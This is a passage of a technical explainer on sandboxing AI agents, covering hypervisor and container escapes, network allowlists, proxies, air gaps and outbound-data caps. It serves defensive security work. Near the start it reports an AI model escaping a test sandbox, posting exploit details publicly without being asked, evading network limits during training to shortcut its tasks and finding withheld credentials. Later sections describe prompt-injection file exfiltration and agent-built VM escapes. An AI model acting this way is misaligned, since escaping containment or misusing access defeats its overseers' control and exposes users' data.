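Mythos Preview also escaped from a sandbox at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's April 2026 system card for the model, an early version was working on a computer that was supposed to reach only a few network services. A simulated user told it to try to escape and message the researcher running the test. The model built a multi-step exploit, gained broad internet access and sent the message. The researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email.

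The model had been told to escape, so the test mostly shows that it could. Without being told to, it also posted details of the exploit on several obscure but public websites, apparently to prove that it had succeeded. Anthropic says the model's weights were on a separate, better-protected system, and that the model didn't show that it could reach them or any of the company's internal services. Anthropic's account doesn't identify the flaw, so outsiders can't tell whether the cause was the kernel, the settings or something else.

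The model's training gives better evidence of what it does unprompted. In about 0.05% of training episodes it tried to get around network restrictions, and in about 0.01% it succeeded, using the same technique as in the test. In every case Anthropic observed, it used the access only to look for data that would let it shortcut its task. These rates are low, but a million episodes at 0.01% would include 100 successful escapes. Telling the model not to do this sort of thing did not always stop it.

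Other early versions searched the memory of running programs and found credentials that Anthropic had withheld. A container that hides other programs from the agent is meant to prevent this, but it has to be set up correctly.

Anthropic has since built a test for unprompted escapes, described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). The test gives models routine tasks in deliberately weak sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in between a fifth and a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did. Simple safeguards added at deployment cut how often models reached outside by up to 96%, which would lower a 30% rate to 1.2%. These are best-effort safeguards for a sandbox that has already failed, and fixing a known hole is better than relying on them.

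### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

A coding agent has to be able to write files in the project folder, and other programs on the same computer read those files. If a program running outside the sandbox treats one of them as instructions, the agent can get a command run there without escaping the sandbox or breaking any of its rules.

Similar trust in project files caused the three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project folder too early, but in those cases a stranger had written the files. In the most direct case, the folder's settings named a command to run automatically, so a developer who downloaded someone's code to review it could run that person's command by opening the folder. The agent's sandbox did not prevent this, because Claude Code itself ran the command before the agent had done anything. Anthropic concluded that software should handle opening a project as cautiously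 as it handles a request from the internet.

In July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven flaws in four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that the agent almost never had to break the sandbox directly. In one Cursor flaw, for example, the agent could alter a program stored in the project, and the editor's Python extension would later run it outside the sandbox with the user's permissions.

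The table sorts the seven by cause. The vendors' responses come from Cohen and colleagues and from Miner's *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (2026).

| Tool | Weak point | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Editor ran commands named in project settings | Misplaced trust | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git extension ran a command planted in the project | Misplaced trust | Fixed |
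| Cursor | Python extension ran a program stored in the project | Misplaced trust | Fixed |
| Codex | "Safe" command skipped approval but could change settings | Misplaced trust | Fixed |
| Antigravity | Editor ran a task defined in the project | Misplaced trust | Downgraded as hard to exploit |
| Antigravity | Sandbox allowed whatever its rules didn't forbid | Misconfiguration | Downgraded as hard to exploit |
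| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Agent could give orders to Docker | Misconfiguration | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI called it informational; Google pointed to its documentation |

None of the seven flaws required a kernel bug to exploit, so gVisor's substitute kernel would not have addressed the cause of any of them. Pillar sells software that watches for this kind of hand-off, so it has an interest in making it look common. But Cursor and OpenAI at least partly fixed five of the seven flaws, which suggests that they took the reports seriously. Google objects that an attacker would first have to trick the user or get them to trust a project containing a prompt injection. That is a real obstacle, but developers often open unfamiliar projects.

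Codex kept a list of commands it treated as safe to run without approval, including one that displays past changes in Git, a program that records a project's history. The rule matched the command's name correctly every time, but it did not check the command's options, some of which make it write files.

Every program outside the sandbox that acts on the agent's files is part of the trusted computing base, whether or not the sandbox's designers knew the program existed. The trusted computing base can grow without anyone deciding to expand it. For example, Miner points out that the settings file in the first Cursor flaw used a format made for Claude Code that Cursor had also started to accept.

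Cohen and colleagues recommend starting from a sandbox that forbids everything not explicitly allowed, asking the user before an agent changes any file that can trigger a command, and running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. The last measure is the most thorough because it doesn't depend on knowing which files are dangerous. It is also hard to apply fully, because the developer will eventually want to run the agent's code on a machine with real data and a network connection.

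## Virtual machines, hypervisors and the hardware beneath them

Programs in a container share the kernel of the physical machine, or host, so one kernel flaw can be enough for a program to escape. A virtual machine gives the agent a simulated computer, or guest, with its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel controls only the guest. To reach the host, it must also get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart.

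### How the processor confines a guest

Simulating every instruction in software would be very slow, so since the mid-2000s Intel and AMD processors have had a guest mode, in which the guest's programs and kernel run directly on the processor at nearly full speed. If the guest's kernel tries an operation that would affect the real machine, the processor pauses the guest, saves its state and hands control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor simulates the operation and then resumes the guest.

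A second mechanism isolates each guest's memory. On an ordinary computer, the kernel keeps a table that translates each program's memory addresses into locations in physical memory. In a virtual machine, the processor does two translations, the first using a table controlled by the guest's kernel and the second using one controlled by the hypervisor. Suppose two guests both use their own page 5. The hypervisor's tables might send the first guest to page 912 of physical memory and the second to page 340. The first guest can make any change to its own table, but it still can't reach page 340, because the hypervisor's table for that guest has no entry leading there.

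The processor applies these checks to every access, and the guest can't change them. That meets two of Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor. The third is that the mechanism be small enough to verify, which depends on how much software the hypervisor adds.

### Why devices are the weak point

A guest with only a processor and memory can't save a file or send a message. Its kernel is written to use a disk, a network card and perhaps a display, so the hypervisor supplies imitations, called emulated devices.

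When the sales agent's script saves a file, the guest's kernel sends the virtual disk a request containing the data's location and length in the guest's memory. A program on the host reads the request, checks the location and length, and copies the data into a file that serves as the disk.

A hostile guest can put any numbers in the request. If the program on the host doesn't check the length, it may write past the end of the space it set aside and overwrite other parts of its own memory. An attacker can sometimes use this mistake to run code on the host. The processor's checks don't prevent this, because the program making the mistake runs outside the guest.

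Every emulated device adds code of this kind. Much of it is intricate because it has to reproduce the quirks of real hardware, some of which is decades old. Devices therefore make up most of a typical virtual machine's attack surface.

### QEMU and Firecracker

On Linux, the hypervisor has two parts. KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, manages the processor's guest mode and the memory tables. A separate program, usually QEMU, supplies most of the devices. QEMU can imitate almost any computer. Firecracker, an alternative that Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote for its cloud, supplies only the devices a small Linux server needs.

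| | QEMU | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated devices | Hundreds to choose from, including displays, sound cards and USB | A handful, mainly disk, network and a text console |
| Lines of code in 2020 | More than 1.4 million | About 50,000 |
| Main language | C | Rust, which prevents most memory errors |
| What else must work | Processor, KVM and the rest of the host's kernel | The same |

Firecracker normally runs inside its own sandbox with a system-call filter, so an attacker who takes it over still has to exploit another flaw to control the host. Users give up Windows guests and most kinds of hardware in exchange for the smaller attack surface. Few coding agents need either. Vercel, a cloud company, describes small virtual machines like this as the standard way to run agents' untrusted code.

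A smaller program can still let a guest write outside the permitted memory. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) reports such a flaw in one of Firecracker's device interfaces. Someone with administrator rights in the guest could use it to crash Firecracker and might be able to run code on the host.

### Escapes by type

Flaws in emulated devices have been documented the longest. VENOM, which the security company CrowdStrike disclosed in 2015, was a memory error in QEMU's emulated floppy-disk controller. The error dated from 2004 and could let a guest run code on the host. Hardly anyone still used floppy disks, but QEMU included the controller by default, and another bug kept the faulty code reachable even after an administrator had disabled the drive.

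Features that connect guest and host are another source of escapes. In March 2025, VMware's owner, Broadcom, fixed three flaws that attackers were already exploiting. One was in a communication channel between guest and host, and another was in the code for shared folders. The third let an attacker escape the sandbox that VMware puts around each virtual machine's process. An attacker with administrator rights in a guest could combine the three to take over the host.

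In 2026 researchers also found several flaws in KVM itself. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) describes Januscape, which went unnoticed for 16 years and let a guest take full control of a host with an Intel or AMD processor. According to Linux Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs*, the error was in KVM's memory management and threatened hosts that let untrusted guests run their own virtual machines, a feature called nested virtualization. GajShield, a security vendor, describes Zapscape, a later flaw that was in the same part of KVM and threatened the same kind of hosts. Hosts that don't offer nested virtualization avoid both flaws. VPNCentral's *PoC Released for ITScape Linux Kernel KVM Escape Vulnerability* reports a third flaw, ITScape, which affected KVM on Arm processors.

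Contests also uncover escapes, because they pay for them. At Pwn2Own, where researchers attack fully updated products in front of the organisers, two teams escaped from VMware's desktop product in 2017. ESXi, VMware's hypervisor for servers, was first exploited there in 2025, through a single arithmetic error, and the finder won $150,000. Google's kvmCTF, which opened in 2024, offers $250,000 for a full escape from a KVM guest, the same amount Google paid for Januscape.

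### What a count of flaws can show

The number of published flaws in a hypervisor depends on how hard people have looked as well as how many flaws there are, so it is a poor basis for comparing hypervisors. The Januscape flaw, for example, was in KVM for 16 years before it was included in the count.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that a single automated run had confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user gain administrator rights. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. The result shows how quickly the number of known flaws can rise when somebody pays for a search, although these flaws were not escapes from virtual machines. Linux was as reliable after the run as before, and it becomes more reliable as its maintainers apply the fixes.

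Contest totals can't be turned into a probability of escape either, because nobody publishes the number of attempts that failed before the contest. Security Point Break (2026) reports that entrants at Pwn2Own's Berlin event used 47 zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) in 2026, up from 29 in 2025. Prize money also rose, from $1,078,750 to $1,298,250, and the zero-day total includes flaws in Windows and other products.

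Published flaws do show where mistakes tend to occur, and one flaw is enough to disprove a claim that a product has none. Overlap between independent searches can also suggest how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 10, with five in common. The first team found half of the second team's flaws, so it may have found about half of all the flaws, which would make the total

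20 × 10 ÷ 5 = 40.

The two teams found 25 different flaws between them, so about 15 would remain. This estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. Pwn2Own records some overlaps. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists an entry in which a researcher broke into Red Hat Linux with two flaws, one of which was already known. But estimating how many flaws a hypervisor has left would require complete lists from several independent searches of the same version.

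### Trail of Bits tests a virtual machine

In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits tested what a capable agent could do to a virtual machine. Dinaburg, who ran the test, had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained partly for developing exploits. The target was a QEMU/KVM guest on a development computer running Debian 12, an older version of Linux that still receives security updates. Dinaburg would normally use this kind of virtual machine as a sandbox.

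The agent's task was to break out of the guest and read a particular file on the host. The agent ran on the host, with a login to the guest and permission to do anything inside it. Dinaburg started it there because a failed attack might crash the guest, which would also stop an agent running inside it. After each success, Dinaburg updated the software and let the agent try again.

| Attempt | Software on the host | Flaws the agent used | Result |
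|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debian 12 with an out-of-date kernel | Januscape, published a few weeks earlier | The host froze before the escape was complete |
| 2 | Debian 12 with the latest kernel on offer | Two flaws in a networking library, both fixed by its developers but not in Debian's package | Escape |
| 3 | QEMU and the library rebuilt from the newest source code | Three zero-days, plus a kernel flaw whose fix had not reached Debian | Escape |

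Dinaburg counts all three as escapes. The first is debatable, because the agent's exploit locked up the computer about an hour into the run and never reached the file. Dinaburg has no doubt that the agent would have got the exploit working with more time, which is plausible given what the agent did next.

The second escape is the most worrying for people who assume that updating their computers is enough. One of the two flaws had a public vulnerability number, but Debian 12 still shipped the affected version. Nobody had labelled the other flaw's fix as a security fix, so it had no number and would not have appeared in any count of published vulnerabilities. Dinaburg had never heard of the library, which gives virtual machines their network connection.

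For the third escape, the agent worked for about 12 hours with little guidance, reading source code and research papers. It found a known flaw in a print server on the host, but AppArmor, a Linux system that restricts what each program may do, stopped the attack. It then searched QEMU, its libraries and the host's kernel until it had found enough flaws to build a reliable escape. At least one of the zero-days was in QEMU.

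### What the test leaves open

This result comes from one model on one developer's machine, so it doesn't establish a success rate. Somebody also had to reboot the host by hand whenever the agent froze it. In a company's data centre, repeated crashes might have alerted the staff before the agent succeeded.

The agent could have cheated because it started outside the guest, though Dinaburg could check the final exploit for cheating. Starting there may also have made the task easier, because a program on the host can look up which software versions the host runs, while an agent confined to the guest might have to guess.

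Dinaburg had also switched off the host's protections against certain processor flaws. The agent noticed and tried to exploit the flaws, but the resulting memory leak was too unreliable to use, so the missing protections don't explain the escapes.

Dinaburg concludes that people can no longer assume that a virtual machine alone will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. The zero-day escape in the test disproves that assumption, but it provides little evidence about how often a typical agent would escape a better-protected machine.

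Firecracker would have closed some of the agent's routes, since it contains neither QEMU nor the networking library, but it would still have relied on KVM and the host's kernel.

### A flaw underneath Firecracker

Two months later, a flaw in the host's kernel affected Firecracker's users. Vercel, which runs each customer's code in a separate Firecracker machine, had offered hackers $1 million in a challenge to break its sandboxes. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Paulos Yibelo, of the security firm pwn.ai, found the flaw in the Linux networking code that handles traffic from guests.

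On Vercel's live service, a guest could use the flaw to read about 32 bytes of the host's memory with each network packet it sent. Reading a megabyte takes about 33,000 packets, which a computer can send in seconds. On laboratory copies of Vercel's setup, Yibelo also crashed the host and took control of it. Vercel said that nobody in the challenge had read a customer's files or secrets, and there were no reports of real attacks.

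iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* puts Firecracker in its headline, but Firecracker didn't contain the flaw. Pwn.ai found no configuration mistake at Vercel either, and considered the sandbox better protected than most. The guest's packets had to go somewhere, and the host's kernel processed them after they left the small, carefully written program. Any cloud provider that separates its customers on the same kernel code has the same exposure.

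Yibelo used GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, for most of the reasoning, while people directed the research and checked the model's findings. A general model with expert help can therefore find such flaws without being trained specially for attacks.

### Why Anthropic's hypervisors held

In May 2026, three months before Trail of Bits published its test, Anthropic reported that its standard components, including hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp, had been dependable. The part that failed was a network proxy the company had built itself. Anthropic's report and Dinaburg's conclusion can both be true, though they seem to conflict.

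Anthropic was describing what had happened in its products, where agents mostly do what users ask. Hardly any users ask an agent to spend 12 hours attacking the hypervisor. If one session in a million included a serious attempt, and every serious attempt succeeded, a company that ran 100,000 sessions would still have about a 90% chance of seeing no escape.

Attackers also prefer the easiest route. Someone who could steal files from Cowork through an approved network address had no reason to use a zero-day exploit against the hypervisor. If Anthropic keeps fixing its own components, attackers will have more reason to try standard ones such as the hypervisor.

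The two statements also concern different software. Cowork uses hypervisors from Apple and Microsoft, while Dinaburg's agent attacked QEMU/KVM. Agents improved quickly over the period, so a good record up to May is weak evidence about later models, especially since an attacker who only reads data may leave no trace.

### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic's Cowork uses a virtual machine as its fixed boundary. The first version ran the whole agent inside the guest, which had its own Linux kernel, files and list of running programs. Anthropic wrote that the guest had access to only the folder the user had chosen and a settings folder. The user's passwords stayed on the host, and the guest received a limited access token for each session. Unlike in Claude Code, no program outside the guest could let a command run without the sandbox.

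With this design, Cowork stopped working altogether when the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the part that communicates with the model to the host, so that Claude could still answer and help fix the problem, but continued to run code inside the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts that code's access to files and the network.

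Users can give Cowork read-only access to a folder, permission to change files but not delete them, or full access. The host must check where a path leads before allowing access, because a link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it.

In July 2026, the company Accomplish AI showed that Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its virtual machine on a Mac. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the agent could reach files across the computer, including cloud credentials. The researchers used a flaw in the Linux kernel to gain administrator rights in the guest. With those rights, the agent could open a shared folder that contained the host's entire file system.

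The hypervisor worked correctly throughout. Anthropic had set up a connection to all the user's files and relied on the guest's kernel to keep ordinary programs from using it. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's May description, which is accurate only for a program without administrator rights. The same article said Anthropic kept the controls inside the guest minimal because stronger ones outside would hold even if the agent took over the guest, but the only control that mattered for this folder was inside the guest.

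Accomplish estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. Linux's maintainers had fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, more than a month before Accomplish published, although SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* calls it a zero-day. Anthropic has since made Cowork run in the cloud by default, but this doesn't protect users who still run it locally. Sharing only the chosen folder would have stopped this escape even with an unpatched guest.

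Two other reports concern attackers who can already run code on the user's computer. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how Cowork on a Mac started its virtual machine without checking whether anyone had altered the disk image. An attacker could plant code in the image that ran every time the guest started. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that the security firm Armadin found a way on Windows to run commands in the guest as administrator and remove its network restrictions.

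Anthropic doesn't consider Armadin's finding a security issue, because the attacker must already have a foothold on the host. That is reasonable if the virtual machine exists only to protect the host from the agent. But an attacker with that foothold may gain a place to work that the company's security software can't monitor.

### What the isolation hid

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which watches each computer's programs and files for signs of an attack. This software detects Cowork's virtual machine only as a single running program, so it can't distinguish an agent writing a report from one searching the shared folder for passwords. When companies considering Cowork asked why, Anthropic explained that the boundary confining the agent also prevents the security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine.

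Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of the agent's activity afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A log can help investigators work out which files an agent copied, but it doesn't stop the copying. A company could put monitoring software inside the guest, but an agent with administrator rights there could tamper with it. Monitoring from the host is safer but covers less, mostly network traffic and changes to shared files.

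### Leaks through the processor and memory

Everything so far depends on the hardware keeping virtual machines apart as documented, even when the hypervisor has been mathematically proved correct.

Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting the work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. Another program can detect these traces by timing its own memory accesses. Spectre, which researchers disclosed in 2018, is the best-known family of attacks that use this side channel to read data the processor should have kept private.

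Processor makers and kernel developers have added protections since then, but researchers keep finding gaps. VMScape, an attack that a team at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, let a guest read memory from the QEMU process on its host. It affected some older Intel processors and every generation of AMD's Zen processors up to Zen 5. On one AMD processor it leaked about 32 bytes per second, which is too slow to copy a large database but fast enough to read a typical 32-byte encryption key in about a second once the attacker has located it. Linux's developers changed the kernel to clear the processor's stored predictions when it switches from a guest to QEMU, which slows most workloads by around 1%.

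Rowhammer can change data as well as reveal it. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in closely packed rows. Reading some rows very rapidly can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. If a flipped bit is in one of the hypervisor's memory tables, an entry might point to a page that belongs to someone else. Manufacturers built defences into newer memory, but in 2025 researchers from ETH Zurich and Google flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 memory modules they tested, all made by SK Hynix. Error-correcting memory, which servers normally use, repairs many of these changes but not all.

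Attacks on hardware are usually harder than exploiting a software flaw, because they depend on the exact processor and memory chips. Dinaburg's agent gave up on attacking the processor and broke through the software instead. As software flaws become rarer, hardware may become a more attractive target.

A cloud provider can reduce the risk by giving each customer a whole physical machine, so that no other customer's data is there to steal or corrupt. This costs more than sharing, and it doesn't protect secrets that the provider keeps on that host. The provider can also keep its master passwords on another machine, so that an agent that reads all of its host's memory won't find them there.

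## Network isolation and its permitted paths

An agent with a network connection can do harm without escaping its virtual machine. If the sales agent can read the customer file and connect to any server, an injected instruction can make it upload the file even if the hypervisor works perfectly. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) argues that the controls on egress, the traffic leaving a protected environment, are therefore as much a part of the sandbox as the virtual machine.

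These controls range from a short list of banned sites to a machine with no connection at all. The table starts with the loosest.

| Design | What it guarantees if it works | Useful work it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered access | No traffic to the listed destinations | Almost none |
| Allowlist | Traffic only to the listed destinations | Open-ended web research, and any service nobody listed |
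| Proxy that makes the agent's requests | Only approved kinds of request get out | Anything the proxy can't interpret |
| One-way link | Data moves in one direction only | Anything that needs a reply |
| No connection | No network traffic | Downloads, live data and AI models hosted elsewhere |

### From a blocklist to an allowlist

Filtered access lets the agent reach any destination that isn't on a blocklist. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic blocks banking and adult sites by default when Cowork browses the web, but not healthcare portals, cloud consoles or password managers. A blocklist like this can keep an agent out of the user's bank account, but it does little to prevent data theft, because an attacker can register a new domain that isn't on it.

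An allowlist blocks every destination that isn't on it. Cloudflare (2026) offers one for its sandboxes, and its example permits only a code-hosting site and a package registry (a service that supplies software libraries). If a developer leaves out a site the agent needs, somebody complains because the agent can't do part of its job, whereas an omission from a blocklist may go unnoticed until after it has led to harm.

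Vercel enforces its allowlist with a firewall on the host, where code inside the virtual machine can't alter it. When a program opens an encrypted connection, the first message normally includes the site's name, unencrypted. The firewall forwards the connection if that name is on the list and drops it otherwise. It applies the same list to DNS queries, the lookups that turn site names into numerical addresses, because a lookup can also carry data out.

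Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* notes that the comparison is exact but covers only the name in the first message. Large hosting providers serve many sites from the same machines, and the encrypted request that follows may name a different site. Many providers reject the mismatch, but the firewall doesn't prevent it by default. The firewall therefore guarantees that traffic goes to machines that serve the approved name, but not that it goes to the approved site.

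Developers can also list numerical addresses, but a policy that lists only these leaves DNS lookups unrestricted. An agent that such a policy limits to a private network could still leak data through lookups.

Vercel's firewall blocks everything when the allowlist is empty. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports a bug in Anthropic's sandbox software, which did not properly enforce its network restrictions if the policy listed no allowed domains. If someone left the list empty to cut a program off completely, the program could still have reached the network. Anthropic has released a fix.

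An allowlist can change during a session. Tuttle suggests allowing access to the package registry while trusted setup code installs what the agent needs, then blocking that access before any code written by the agent runs.

### Proxies that make the request

A proxy can check what the agent is asking for as well as where the request is going. For example, a rule might let the agent submit results to one page of a service but not read anything there. The proxy decrypts the agent's request, tests it against the rules and then makes its own connection to the destination. For the decryption to work, the sandbox has to accept a certificate that the proxy controls. Vercel and Cloudflare both create a separate certificate for each sandbox.

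The proxy can also add a password or API key (a secret code that identifies a customer to an online service) after the request leaves the sandbox. The agent never holds the key, but it can still misuse the account, so Tuttle recommends giving the key only the permissions the job needs.

In Vercel's system, a rule that sends certain requests through a developer's own proxy doesn't block other requests to the same site, though it is easy to read it that way. Those requests go straight to their destination unless the developer adds a final rule that rejects everything the earlier rules didn't match. Vercel can add keys to web requests but not to connections to Postgres, a common type of database, so an agent that queries a Postgres database directly will generally need the password inside the sandbox.

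Keeping keys out of the sandbox also shifts the risk to whatever decides where to send them. *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a flaw that Docker has fixed in its sandbox product. After a user approved another developer's add-on kit, a malicious update to the kit could redirect the user's API keys to an attacker's server.

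### How files left Cowork through an approved address

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork, a security company showed how an attacker could steal a user's files from it. Willison (2026) notes that Cowork's allowlist was meant to protect users from this kind of theft.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a demonstration in which a user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents and to a file containing a hidden prompt injection. The injection included the attacker's Anthropic API key. When the user asked for help with the documents, Cowork uploaded one containing financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account. It never asked the user for approval, and the attacker could then ask Claude questions about the file.

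The proxy enforcing the allowlist let the upload through because Anthropic's address was on the list. But all of Anthropic's API customers, including the attacker, use that address. Only the API key inside the request showed whose account would receive the file, and the proxy didn't check it.

The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, but in a second scenario PromptArmor also got the more resistant Opus 4.5 to hand over customer records. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in the claude.ai chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged the report without fixing the problem.

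Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a grant of capability, which gives the agent every function that anyone can reach at that address. It previously treated entries as safe destinations, which it concluded was a mistake. Listing Anthropic's own address let the agent use the model, but also let it upload files to any Anthropic account.

Even Cloudflare's two-item example allows uploads as well as downloads, because anyone with an account can publish files on a code-hosting site or a package registry. To know what an allowlist permits, an administrator has to find out what each listed service lets any user do, including an attacker who supplies the login. This can change whenever a service adds a feature.

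Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that reads the requests Cowork's virtual machine sends to Anthropic. The proxy forwards only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, since those servers could otherwise act as a relay to addresses that aren't on the list.

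The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because, according to Anthropic, its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, whereas the request's origin is clear inside the virtual machine. That is a good argument against checking on the servers, but a weaker one against checking on the user's own computer, outside the virtual machine. Vercel's firewall similarly runs outside the virtual machine, on Vercel's hosts. An agent that gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine might be able to disable a proxy there, and outside researchers have obtained such rights in Cowork on both Mac and Windows.

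The fix also helps only with traffic that passes through the proxy. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that Cowork's web search and web page tools bypass its egress controls, and recommends turning web search off unless the user needs it. A search query sends text outside the user's control, and an injected instruction can influence that text.

### Approved servers that pass data on

A check on destinations also works only if approved servers don't forward what they receive. On October 12, 2026, the security startup AIR published a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that breaks this condition. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the flaw involves digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity to each other. An agent could send an approved server a specially made certificate, and the server's handling of it could trigger a request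 that carried data from the sandbox to an attacker's server, without the sandbox contacting that server itself.

This flaw is separate from PwnEscape, which let a guest on Vercel's service read its host's memory. Here the virtual machine kept the guest isolated from its host, and the firewall correctly identified every connection as going to an approved server.

Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, told Smalley that the leak is very hard to patch and that Vercel had asked for time because it didn't yet know how. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, but couldn't rule it out. AIR is a security company with an interest in publicity, but its claim that the leak is hard to patch is plausible, because the behaviour that leaks the data occurs on a server that Vercel may not control. A firewall that decrypted every connection and opened its own might help, but Vercel would then handle far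 more of its customers' private traffic. A shorter allowlist would also help, because each server on it is a potential relay.

Other services can also become relays. Package services, for example, are designed to fetch files from elsewhere, and one was involved in a 2026 incident at OpenAI.

### One-way links

Some organisations limit the direction of traffic instead of its destination. A data diode is a link that carries data only one way. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at the sending end and only a light detector at the receiving end. No software error or stolen password can make the detector send light back. This guarantee depends on hardware simple enough for an engineer to inspect, whereas a firewall is rarely that simple.

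A one-way link protects against different risks depending on its direction. A power station might use an outward link to publish its readings while making it impossible to send commands in. An intelligence agency might use an inward link to bring public documents into a secret network without letting secrets out. An agent on that network could still read a prompt injection in one of the documents and damage files there, but it couldn't use the link to send anything to the attacker. Secrets can leave through an outward link, but no injection can arrive through it.

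Nothing that requires a reply works over a one-way link. An agent behind one can't search the web or call a model hosted elsewhere, so the model has to run on the protected side. Copying a file is also harder, because the receiver can't confirm each part or request anything missing as it normally would. The sender therefore has to include extra data that lets the receiver repair gaps. A second link in the opposite direction would solve these problems, but it would also restore the two-way channel that the first was meant to prevent.

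### Machines with no connection

The strictest design has no network link. Cloud companies offer a software version, a setting that blocks all outgoing traffic, but it is only as reliable as the code that enforces it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an AWS mode meant to cut agents' code off from outside networks did not fully isolate it. AWS has since made changes.

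An air gap is a physical separation between a network and every other network. It removes the need to trust a firewall, but people still have to get software updates in and results out, usually by carrying them. The best-known attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. Stuxnet could spread on USB drives, and Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* lists it among the malware that exploited software flaws to start running from one. It could do its damage without sending anything back because its makers had built the sabotage plan into the program.

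Stuxnet had an unusual purpose, but it travelled the same way as other malware built to cross air gaps. The security company ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 publicly known malware frameworks (sets of programs that work together) of this kind, covering about 15 years. All were designed for some form of espionage and used USB drives to carry data across.

Most of the malware frameworks first infected an internet-connected computer. The malware then reached the isolated network on a portable drive that an employee used in both places, and stolen files later came out on the same drive. In rarer cases no connected computer was involved, and somebody on site seems to have handled the drive. About half of the frameworks could only carry data out. Attackers could not send new commands to these frameworks, so the malware could do only what its makers had programmed in advance. An AI agent on the isolated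 network would be less restricted, since it could adapt its plan to what it found without outside help.

Researchers have also shown many ways to send data across an air gap without a drive, using covert channels of the sort that worried Lampson. ESET found no confirmed case of a real attack that used one. Such attacks could have gone unnoticed, because isolated computers don't send reports to security companies, and several of the frameworks operated for years before anyone exposed them. Still, an attacker has little reason to develop a covert channel while employees carry drives across the gap, and ESET sensibly advises organisations to deal with the drives first.

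Attackers have continued to breach isolated systems with USB drives. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a later ESET report on GoldenJackal, a group that relies on USB drives to reach isolated systems and has stolen data from those of European governments at least three times. No network traffic crossed the air gaps, which is what an air gap guarantees. To stop files from crossing as well, an organisation has to inspect, restrict or ban every drive, even though drives are the main way an isolated machine can be useful to the outside world.

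### A cap on outbound data

If some data has to leave the network, a defender can limit how much. In May 2025, Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its models' weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these controls as preliminary, and more experimental than most of the other security measures the company adopted at the time.

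The idea relies on the enormous size of the weights, which normally makes them inconvenient to handle but here makes them hard to steal. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte (10¹² bytes, with eight bits in each byte) and the cap is one megabit (10⁶ bits) per second. Copying them out would take

(8 × 10¹² bits) ÷ (10⁶ bits per second) = 8,000,000 seconds,

or about 93 days. An attacker whom the security team discovers after a week would have at most about 76 gigabytes, less than 8% of the file.

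Both numbers are illustrations, and the protection depends heavily on the second, the cap. At one gigabit per second, which an ordinary office network can reach, the same theft takes about two hours and 13 minutes. Keeping the cap low is difficult because the computers that run a model also have to send its answers to customers. The cap must also apply to the machines' combined traffic. If ten machines each had a one-megabit-per-second allowance, an attacker who controlled all ten could finish in just over nine days.

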